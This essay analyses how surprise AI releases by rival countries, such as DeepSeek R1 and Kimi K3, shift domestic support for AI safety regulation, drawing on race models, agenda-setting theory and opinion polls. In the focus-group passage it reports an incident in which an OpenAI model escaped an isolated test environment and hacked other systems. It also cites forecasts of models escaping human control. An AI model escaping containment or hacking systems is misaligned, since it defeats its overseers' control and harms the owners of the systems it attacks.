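# How a Rival's Surprise AI Release Changes Domestic Support for AI Safety Regulation

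## What a surprise release is and how its effect on regulation can be measured

Rules on AI safety oblige developers to test their systems, report incidents or, in the strictest versions, hold back a model that the government judges too dangerous. One reason political support for such rules shifts is the sudden discovery that a rival country has better AI than people thought. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on the morning of Monday 27 January 2025. It displaced ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and US technology shares plunged the same day, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called the new model "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry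 and dents America's swagger* described the phrase as perhaps the best summary of the mood. By Monday the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, had repeated the comparison there and warned that without a lead from Congress "we are going to fall behind" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Within a week, politicians responded to the DeepSeek app with at least three different policies. Schumer wanted Congress to resume its bipartisan work on AI. President Trump told American companies to concentrate on winning. Representative John Moolenaar wanted tighter limits on the chips China could buy, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. Only Schumer's approach had any obvious room for safety rules.

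### Believed and shown

A surprise demonstration is a public release or test showing that a rival's capability is closer or greater than most decision-makers had believed. The size of the surprise depends on both what people believed and what they then saw. A rival can therefore make great progress without surprising anyone who expected it, while a fairly ordinary product can cause a panic if people had expected much less.

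The "believed" side is easiest to establish for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, because the US government had already published an estimate. In an evaluation dated 1 May, the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026; called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), put the best Chinese model it had tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. CAISI used a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities for 35 models on 16 sets of tests, and V4 came out level with GPT-5, an OpenAI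 model then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models only two months old.

US policymakers had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). By 13 August, a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Department described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind". That is roughly two to five months shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months, a revision made over one summer. Few episodes allow even this rough a comparison.

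People can also misjudge what a release shows. A week after Kimi K3 came out, and after days of reaction from politicians, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found the model well below the best American ones at hacking tasks.

The timing of the DeepSeek surprise is hard to pin down. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, the model behind the app, on 20 January as equal to OpenAI's o1, but an earlier model, V3, had come out in December with its training cost of about $6 million already public. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that V3 should have been the news, and that it was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He reasoned that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat worse than the American models of the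 year before, which accounted for perhaps another factor of two in cost. A training bill one-eighth the size of the American one would therefore have been on trend. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company got there first.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter chip controls in the same essay, so the estimates deserve some caution, but the dates don't depend on them. The release mainly surprised non-specialists, because specialists had a month's warning. Most of Washington still held what CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described as the conventional wisdom, that American firms had a decisive advantage because they could afford far more computing power.

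A rival's steady progress is different from a surprise release. In RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts sketched a future in which Chinese firms work cheap models into factories and cities year after year, until American policymakers slowly realise that they backed the wrong approach. That could be a heavier defeat for the United States than any single launch, but it has no date, so nobody can compare the rules before it with the rules after.

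### Six episodes

| Date | Demonstration | Surprised audience | What surprised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik 1, a Soviet satellite | US public and government | The Soviet Union reached orbit first |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | Chinese public and officials | A machine won a game that most Chinese thought beyond machines |
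| November 2022 | ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Chinese officials and technology firms | The quality of an American general-purpose chatbot |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | US investors and politicians | A Chinese model came near American ones at a far lower reported cost |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos, from Anthropic | US and Chinese governments | A jump in hacking ability, after which Anthropic restricted access |
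| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | US policymakers | A Chinese model performed near the frontier, months ahead of estimates |

The six cases differ more than they appear to in a table. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Sputnik frightened Americans because they learned both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was critical. AlphaGo's lesson was mostly about the importance of the technology. Most Chinese had been confident that no machine could beat a Go champion, according to the Belfer Center, so the match changed their minds about what AI could do as well as about who was ahead in it. A surprise also has to reach people who care about it. More than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the games, while most Americans barely noticed, according to the Asia Society.

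ChatGPT appeared one month after the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so either event could have caused any change in Chinese policy that winter. Brandon Kirk Williams's *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025) treats the two as twin earthquakes. Claude Mythos came from an American company, so for Washington it was a surprise that didn't come from a rival. Comparing it with a rival's release helps to separate alarm at what AI can do from alarm at who has it.

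Both CSIS and RUSI denied that R1 was a true Sputnik moment. The model still depended on American-designed chips, and Roberts reserved the term for a case in which China actually overtakes the United States. This matters less for the study of regulation than it might seem, because politicians respond to the gap they believe exists. A surprise demonstration must abruptly change what people believe, whether or not it changes which country leads.

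### Rules for developers and rules for rivals

Much confusion about these episodes comes from counting every new AI measure as "regulation". Safety provisions bind domestic developers in order to reduce harm from AI, while rival-directed restrictions limit what the rival can buy or sell. The same politicians often propose both in the same week.

Export controls belong to the second kind. They bar companies from selling certain goods abroad or require them to get a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, revising them as sellers found ways to keep exporting within the limits. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could legally ship its H800 chip to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained on H800s. The controls restrict American sellers in order to limit Chinese capability, and tightening them does not make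 American models safer for their users.

Open weights limit what any regulator can do. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that permits commercial use and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). No government can recall such a model. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that American regulators also have no direct control over a Chinese company's decision to publish.

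The race argument starts from this asymmetry and holds that domestic rules must be light, or development fast, because a rival would otherwise win. David Sacks, an investor and White House technology adviser, summarised it the day after Kimi K3's release: "The rest of the world won't play by our rules". The same asymmetry can support the opposite conclusion, since a country that cannot stop foreign models may want more testing and stronger defences at home. The evidence also has to show which conclusion politicians reach.

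Preemption is specific to federal systems. A federal law or order preempts state rules when it blocks states from making or enforcing their own. A preemption bill may or may not replace the state rules with a national safety standard, and the only way to tell is to read the rest of the bill.

### What "appetite" means, and what can happen to it

People who say that a shock raised or ended support for regulation may mean any of four things: public opinion, as measured by polls; what politicians say in speeches, hearings and posts; bills introduced; or rules in force. Each step takes much more effort than the last. Answering a survey takes almost none. A bill in the US Congress needs only one sponsor, so Senator Josh Hawley could propose cutting American AI ties with China within days of the DeepSeek panic. A statute needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature, despite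 objections from those who will have to comply.

The four measures can diverge. A majority of the public may want testing while Congress debates chips, and legislators may introduce many bills that never get a vote. Speech is the easiest to collect and probably the easiest to misread. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, delivered the day after the first speech, Schumer asked colleagues of both parties to pass AI legislation and "make the investments necessary" for an American victory. A researcher could code that sentence as support for AI legislation, as a race argument, or as both.

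A surprise release can have four results. Weakening means that a legislature or agency drops, narrows or delays a safety provision because of the shock. Strengthening means that it adds, widens or brings forward a provision because of the shock. Redirection means that demand for government action rises, but for measures against the rival rather than domestic developers. Absorption means that discussion changes for a while but safety provisions continue on their earlier path.

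These responses can occur together in one country. After a shock, Congress might tighten export controls (redirection) while a state legislature continues with a testing bill it had already drafted (absorption). It therefore makes more sense to ask about one provision in one place than about "the American response".

### Five questions for any episode

1. What was the trend before the shock? A bill that was already failing will probably go on failing, whatever a Chinese company releases.
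2. Did a provision change? That means the text of a law, order or regulation, or the way officials enforce it. If only the talk changed, the outcome is absorption.
3. Whom does the change bind? Lighter or heavier duties on domestic developers point to weakening or strengthening. New limits on the rival's purchases or products point to redirection.
4. Did those who changed it cite the shock? A yes is suggestive, no more. Sacks cited Kimi K3 against a proposal for government approval of new models, but had championed the same hands-off policy for years, as Axios noted.
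5. Was the change still there a year later? Emergency measures lapse, and courts or successors undo others. For Kimi K3 nobody can answer this before July 2027.

Skipping the first question and comparing only the rules before and after a release can be badly misleading, as the DeepSeek case shows. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main federal measure on AI safety, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Anyone who listed federal safety provisions in December 2024 and again in March 2025 would find the order missing from the second list. Because the DeepSeek panic fell between those dates, the release would appear to have weakened regulation.

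Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, a week before the shock reached Washington. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 actions of the previous administration that Trump cancelled that day. Three days later, a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI "dominance". The second order mentions neither China nor DeepSeek.

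There is little sign that the White House saw DeepSeek's news coming when it revoked the order, although R1 came out the same day and V3 was already a month old. David Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune on 28 January that the administration appeared as blindsided as investors were. Sacks later said that DeepSeek's success reinforced Trump's decision to revoke the order, according to that week's newsletter from the consultancy FGS Global (2025). A careless reader could count this remark as a yes to question four, but a justification given a week after the signature cannot have caused the revocation.

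A fairer comparison starts on 27 January 2025, with Biden's order already revoked. Researchers can then test whether the review that Trump ordered on 23 January went further or faster than it would have without the shock. They can also study places where less else was changing, such as California, which had the same governor before and after the shock.

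## Theories of why a rival's surprise would weaken or strengthen safety rules

Game theorists who model technology races expect a rival's surprise to change how cautious a country believes it can be. Political scientists who study how issues reach a legislature expect it to shift people's attention but leave their views on what to do mostly unchanged. Both groups developed their theories well before the DeepSeek panic, with other cases in mind. Because their predictions differ, evidence from each episode can help show which theory is more accurate.

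### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then picks a level of caution *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's caution. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

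The remaining variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and both know that the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the rival 0.3, a lead of 0.6. If the leader chooses caution of 0.6, its score is 0.3, and the rival can only draw level by dropping every precaution. If the leader chooses 0.7, its score falls to 0.2, and the rival can win with caution just under 0.1. So 0.6 is the most caution the leader can choose without letting the rival overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the rival's capability is 0.8 instead, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's caution is limited to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, even though the leader's capability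 has not changed.

The general rule follows from the rival's choice between overtaking and staying put. If the lead is Δ and the leader's caution is *s*, the rival must reduce its own caution below *s* − Δ to overtake, so winning is worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The rival stays put as long as losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can maintain caution of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.6 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 allows caution of only 0.2 and leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Better relations help a great deal when the lead is wide but rather little when it is narrow.

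A surprise demonstration complicates the model because the leader had misjudged its lead. Armstrong and colleagues did not work through that case, but their payoffs can be applied to it. With enmity again at 1, a leader that believes it is 0.6 ahead when its true lead is 0.1 chooses caution of 0.6. That exceeds its true lead by 0.5, so a rival that knows the true gap can win with caution just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster is about 50%. Once the leader learns the truth, it cuts its caution to 0.1 and wins, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

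Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners whenever those capabilities are close, even if both teams are strong. Full knowledge is therefore more dangerous than partial knowledge between bitter enemies when µ is 2, but the order can reverse when enmity and µ are lower, as the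 right-hand column shows.

The model gives no simple answer about whether a government should publish estimates of Chinese capability. It also doesn't include a government; teams set their own level of caution, and a company can skimp on testing without any change in the law. Using the model to forecast what happens to safety provisions requires assuming that a legislature loosens its rules for the same reason a team would cut its precautions.

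### When luck matters, information can help

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up for a contest between two states but dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. The first state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *k* is a state's score and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* approaches infinity, the higher score always wins and the formula for the leader's caution becomes the one in the older model.

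In one model of a race, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, the order switches at *m* = 6.

News about a rival can lead states to take more or fewer precautions. Two states that learn they are far apart may compete less hard, while two that learn they are close may drop precautions to get ahead. The second effect depends on how much a small gain in speed improves the chance of winning. Between equals, a small cut in caution raises that chance by *m*/4 times the size of the cut, where *m* falls as luck becomes more important. Close rivals who know they are close therefore restore their precautions quickly as luck matters more. States that know only their own capability do so more slowly because they expect a wider gap between winner and loser, which a little luck seldom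 overturns.

The effect of a surprise release therefore depends on the gap it reveals and on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a small lead is worth little in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and a lot when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. New frontier models look like iterations, which would make the AI race the more dangerous kind. But both mathematical models assume a single finish line, while AI companies release new models every few months, so losing one round is much less final than losing the modeled race.

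Two of the paper's historical examples are from October 1957. Sputnik was a public demonstration that revealed a small gap, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, speeded it up. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages" but did not show the missiles. Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind and give up. The US Air Force believed enough of the boast to expect hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

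If misperception had been driving the race, correcting it should have slowed the buildup, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The case is decent evidence that a false belief can start a race, but it offers little support for the idea that accurate information will end one. It also concerns speed and quantity rather than safety. For cuts in safety, the authors rely more on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. The project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

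Two further results make the effect harder to predict. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds off on deploying until it catches up, so a closing gap brings new danger. If they are very hostile, the shared risk can fall when the laggard catches up, presumably because it no longer has to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modelled the case where the loser's work can cause a disaster too, which seems closer to AI, since people use American and Chinese models at the same time. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. With enmity at 0.9, equal responsibility for safety and no information about capabilities, the caution each state chooses falls by up to 45%.

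### Old proposals and new problems

In these models, caution adjusts automatically when the gap changes, but in a real legislature somebody has to persuade colleagues that the gap is a problem, write a bill and find the votes. Most problems never get that far. Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that governments have too little attention and money to address every problem, and that some proposals reach the agenda but never become policy.

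The political scientist John Kingdon offered the most widely used account of how an issue gets onto the policy agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three largely independent streams, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The first is problems, which compete for attention; the second is proposals, which specialists develop inside and outside government; and the third is politics, which includes changes in the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which policy entrepreneurs can join the three. These are people who put time and money into a favoured solution and, when a problem comes up, show that their solution fits it.

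Drafting a workable law takes much longer than a burst of public attention lasts, so usually only proposals that already exist have a chance of passing. Even then, most bursts of attention end before a law passes.

Focusing events open some of these windows. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and asked why only some of them changed policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and explains that they work differently in different fields. A rival's AI release only partly fits this description. It is sudden, but on the day of the release it has usually harmed only shareholders. An oil spill pollutes a coast, and domestic law can punish the company responsible. When a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model, the harm lies in the future, people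 disagree about what it is, and American safety law cannot reach the company.

Kingdon's theory applies when people can reasonably see one event as several different problems, as they can with a rival's surprise release. A supporter of chip controls can point out that the rival trained its model on chips the controls should have stopped, while an opponent can use the same fact to argue that the controls don't work. A lobbyist for preempting state AI laws can note that the rival's developers don't have to deal with 50 state legislatures. Someone who has already drafted a testing bill can ask who tested the foreign model that thousands of people downloaded overnight. None of them needs a new idea, and each would lose valuable days looking for one. The theory therefore predicts that each camp will treat the release as proof of what it already believed, and Washington's three quick responses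 to the DeepSeek app seem to fit that prediction.

If that is right, a shock makes every side argue harder without changing the balance between them. The effect on the law then depends on who holds power at the time and whose bill is ready, so the same release could weaken a safety provision in one jurisdiction and have no effect in another.

The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. DeLeo and colleagues report the complaint that researchers use its terms without agreed definitions or measurements. They counted 334 articles applying the framework between 2014 and 2022, and about two-thirds dealt with health, governance or the environment. Technology and defence were among the many fields that made up the last 19%. To test the theory on AI, a researcher would have to record each camp's position before the surprise release and compare it with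 what the same people said afterwards.

### Whether deregulation buys security

The race argument is one of those ready-made positions. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) sets aside whether "race" is a good metaphor and considers only whether dropping safety oversight would make a country more secure. Abiri calls this policy the Regulation Sacrifice, in which a country wins first and writes the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting there first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

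The evidence is best on the first point. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, partly because both countries' models were nearing full marks. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times the computing capacity and nearly 12 times the private investment. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication and researchers moving between companies and countries.

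On the second point, Abiri cites companies that say clear governance rules streamline their work. Much of the research on the question concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and a pollution standard is not much like a power to stop a release. The effect of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. A three-month hold would use up over a third of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated in May 2026, and all of a lead at the bottom of Khanna's range.

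The third claim covers harms over different periods. Abiri expects unregulated models to help with cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, later to put biological weapons within reach of modest groups, and in the long run to escape human control. A country that removes its safeguards suffers these harms along with everyone else, and if its rival does the same, both end up less safe. Abiri concedes that removing safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

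Defenders of the race reply, with good reason, that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country that is ahead can pause to test its systems, while one that is level with its rival cannot slow down without losing. The formula Δ/*e* expresses the same idea. Most of Abiri's evidence about convergence does not refute this argument, because the lead can be temporary. Eight months is a long time to test a model, if the time is used for testing.

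But the formula makes the reply a much stronger case for staying ahead than for having no rules. In the race model, the lead that allows caution is a lead in capability. A team that gets ahead by dropping precautions raises its score but not its capability, so it has already given up the caution that the lead was supposed to allow. Better chips, more researchers or tighter export controls could widen the capability gap without changing domestic rules. Deregulation helps only if it makes developers more capable in some lasting way and the country later uses that advantage to improve safety.

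In the race model, a country whose lead is too small to keep under strict safety rules can still gain by adopting them alone. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, a leader without a safety law picks caution of 0.2, wins the race, and gets an expected payoff of 0.2. If a law commits it to complete safety, the rival can win while being careful, and does best with caution just under 0.9. The regulated country then loses the race but gets about 0.45, because the rival has about a 90% chance of success and, at this level of enmity, that success is worth half as much to the country as its own. Once enmity passes about 0.87, the law leaves the country worse off than having no law, and at 1 its expected payoff under the law is zero. Much of the disagreement between Abiri and the advocates of racing is probably about enmity, or how bad it would be if China built a powerful AI first and built it safely.

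### Predictions that separate the theories

1. **Gap or publicity.** If the race model is right, safety provisions suffer most when the believed lead becomes very small. A release that cuts it to three months should do more damage than one that causes a bigger sensation but leaves most of the lead in place. In agenda theory the size of the response follows the sensation.

2. **A country that learns it is far behind.** Politicians who use the race argument would loosen the rules to catch up. The equations point the other way. When luck plays no part, the trailing side's caution is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which rises with the gap up to a ceiling unless enmity is total. Chinese regulation after ChatGPT is the natural test.

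3. **A surprise from a domestic company.** This widens the lead, so race theory gives no reason to cut safety provisions and some reason to add them. If the same politicians demand lighter rules after a domestic breakthrough as after a foreign one, the gap was not what moved them.

4. **Changed minds.** Agenda theory implies that nearly everyone will hold the position they held a month earlier, with a new example attached. Former supporters of safety rules who drop them and cite the rival's progress would be good evidence for the race model. Former opponents who come round to testing because a powerful foreign model is loose would be evidence against both theories in their simple forms.

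5. **The age of the bill.** Measures that pass soon after a shock should have drafts, sponsors or close relatives from before it, if Kingdon is right. A law that officials designed from nothing in response to the release would count against the theory.

6. **What happens when the news turns out to be exaggerated.** Suppose that testers find the rival's model weaker than it first seemed. A government that was responding to the gap should restore what it cut. One that was responding to attention will probably do nothing, because by then the window has closed.

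7. **Whether anyone spends the lead.** People who sincerely want a lead in order to buy time for safety should propose stricter testing when estimates of the lead grow, and should be able to say in advance how many months would be enough. Abiri's account implies that this moment keeps receding, with a short lead serving as a reason to hurry and a long one as proof that light rules work.

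## Opinion polls and survey experiments on safety and competition with China

Voters who hear that China has caught up in AI might decide that safety rules are too burdensome, or they might keep their existing views. A poll taken after a surprise release cannot show which happened, because many other things change in the same weeks. Survey experiments are better at answering this because researchers choose at random who reads a message. Any difference between readers and non-readers that is too large to be chance must then come from the message.

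### Messages about rivalry and messages about danger

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019 through GovAI, the research group where both worked. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes their experiment on an AI arms race between the two countries. All respondents read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior National Security Council official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

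Zhang and Dafoe then asked how much people agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on military investment barely predicted their views on cooperation.

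Only the Musk article had much effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead had no clear effect, perhaps because all participants, including those who read no article, had already heard that a race was under way. The experiment also measured support for military spending and for cooperation, neither of which is a safety provision for domestic developers.

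Lee, Larsen and Wu ran a later experiment in China, reported in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*. They reminded some internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then asked participants how willing they were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government. They found that the reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies. Sharing data is very different from opposing a safety law, but the result is some evidence that rivalry can make people less guarded.

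News of harm, by contrast, increases support for restricting AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that Americans who were told about deceptive uses of AI in political campaigns were more likely than the control group to support a complete stop to AI development and to want regulators to put safety before innovation. Support for a complete stop was already high in the control group of one study, at 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats.

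After a rival's release, reports that a Chinese model has caught up with American ones could resemble the article about staying ahead, while reports that anyone can download a model that helps hackers could resemble the news about deception. If these experiments are a guide, the second kind of coverage should change public opinion more and raise support for safety rules.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave similar results, though without random assignment. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to arguments for AI safety rules. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants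 had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the case for worrying about catastrophe became much more persuasive.

The biggest recorded shift in opinion towards faster AI development comes from a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, which asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, so the margin for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

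This poll comes closer than any of the experiments to testing the race argument, but it has no control group. Some people may have changed their answer because the questions in between revealed what interested the pollster, and the pollster reported no counterargument between the two questions. A real surprise release reaches people along with rebuttals, jokes and other news, so its effect is probably smaller. Although the poll's design favoured speed, limits still led by 17 points.

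The same poll found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. People who hold this view may still support such an agreement. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

### Eight possible laws in seven countries

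In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options that differ in several features. Researchers combine the features at random so they can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical AI policies, presented in pairs. Each policy aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology firms in charge, and operated at either the national or international level. The survey ran in December 2025 and covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

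People chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The method understates all these preferences because it counts pairs in which both policies share the feature being measured. If the computer drew the two policies in each pair independently, half the pairs had the same objective, and people chose the safety policy in about 62% of the rest.

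The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents were still among the most supportive of regulating AI in general. *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?* found that 85% of respondents agreed that their government should regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the public in China and India gives more weight to growth from technology, which would explain how people can want firm regulation without wanting it to put safety first.

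People in the two leading AI powers also differed from those in the other five countries, who preferred international to national regulation. The Chinese preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. This may reflect rivalry, but none of the policies in the experiment came with a warning that a competitor might pull ahead. The experiment therefore measures how much people value safety when nobody has raised that concern.

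### Before and after the DeepSeek panic

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group for stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,228 Americans online from 19 to 21 January 2025, a week before the panic over DeepSeek's R1. Almost no one outside the industry had noticed the model yet, so the survey happens to provide a good baseline for public opinion.

When AIPI asked people to choose between safety mandates and no regulation of AI developers, 73% chose the mandates and 7% chose no regulation. Under the mandates, companies could release their most advanced models only after a government board certified that they had dealt with extreme risks. Support was 74% among both Republicans and Democrats. The wording favored the mandates, since it mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks when describing them but gave no benefits of leaving developers unregulated.

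AIPI also asked people to choose between two ways of keeping a lead over China. Export controls and security requirements to restrict China got 45%, subsidies and limits on regulation to speed up America got 25%, and 30% were not sure. Americans already preferred restrictions on China over deregulation before DeepSeek's app reached the top of the charts, so the same preference in a later poll cannot be attributed to the shock.

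Two polls followed soon after the panic. The opinion site Issues & Insights and the pollster TIPP surveyed 1,478 adults on 29–31 January. The site's *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* reports that 60% were very or somewhat concerned about China "potentially surpassing the U.S." in AI, and that 54% favoured more government investment in AI to stay competitive, while 30% opposed it. Morning Consult then surveyed 2,076 registered voters on 13–15 February for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 74% were very or somewhat concerned that China's rapid advances could threaten national security, and 72% agreed that the United States should restrict chip sales to China.

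The 60% and 74% figures come from polls with different samples and questions, so the rise is not good evidence that alarm grew over the two weeks. Morning Consult sampled voters rather than all adults, asked about national security rather than about being overtaken, and first told respondents that China's latest models were "on par" with American ones. Its chip question first stated that China relies on American-designed chips, which more or less assumes that a restriction would work.

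In the ARI poll, only about 43% of voters had heard of DeepSeek two and a half weeks after the panic, even though the event had dominated Washington. About 82% had heard of ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but 40% had heard only of ChatGPT.

I&I/TIPP asked about investment and Morning Consult about chips. Neither asked about safety rules for American companies, so the two surveys closest to the shock cannot show whether it weakened the 73% support that AIPI had measured. The polling firm Change Research did ask about domestic rules on 23–28 March, two months after the DeepSeek shock. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,299 registered voters surveyed, including majorities of both parties' supporters, wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally.

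### A lead that few Americans believed in

The public response may have been muted partly because people were less surprised. Ordinary Americans never seem to have shared Washington's confidence that the United States was comfortably ahead. In the 2018 survey, 46% rated American AI research above average or best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's.

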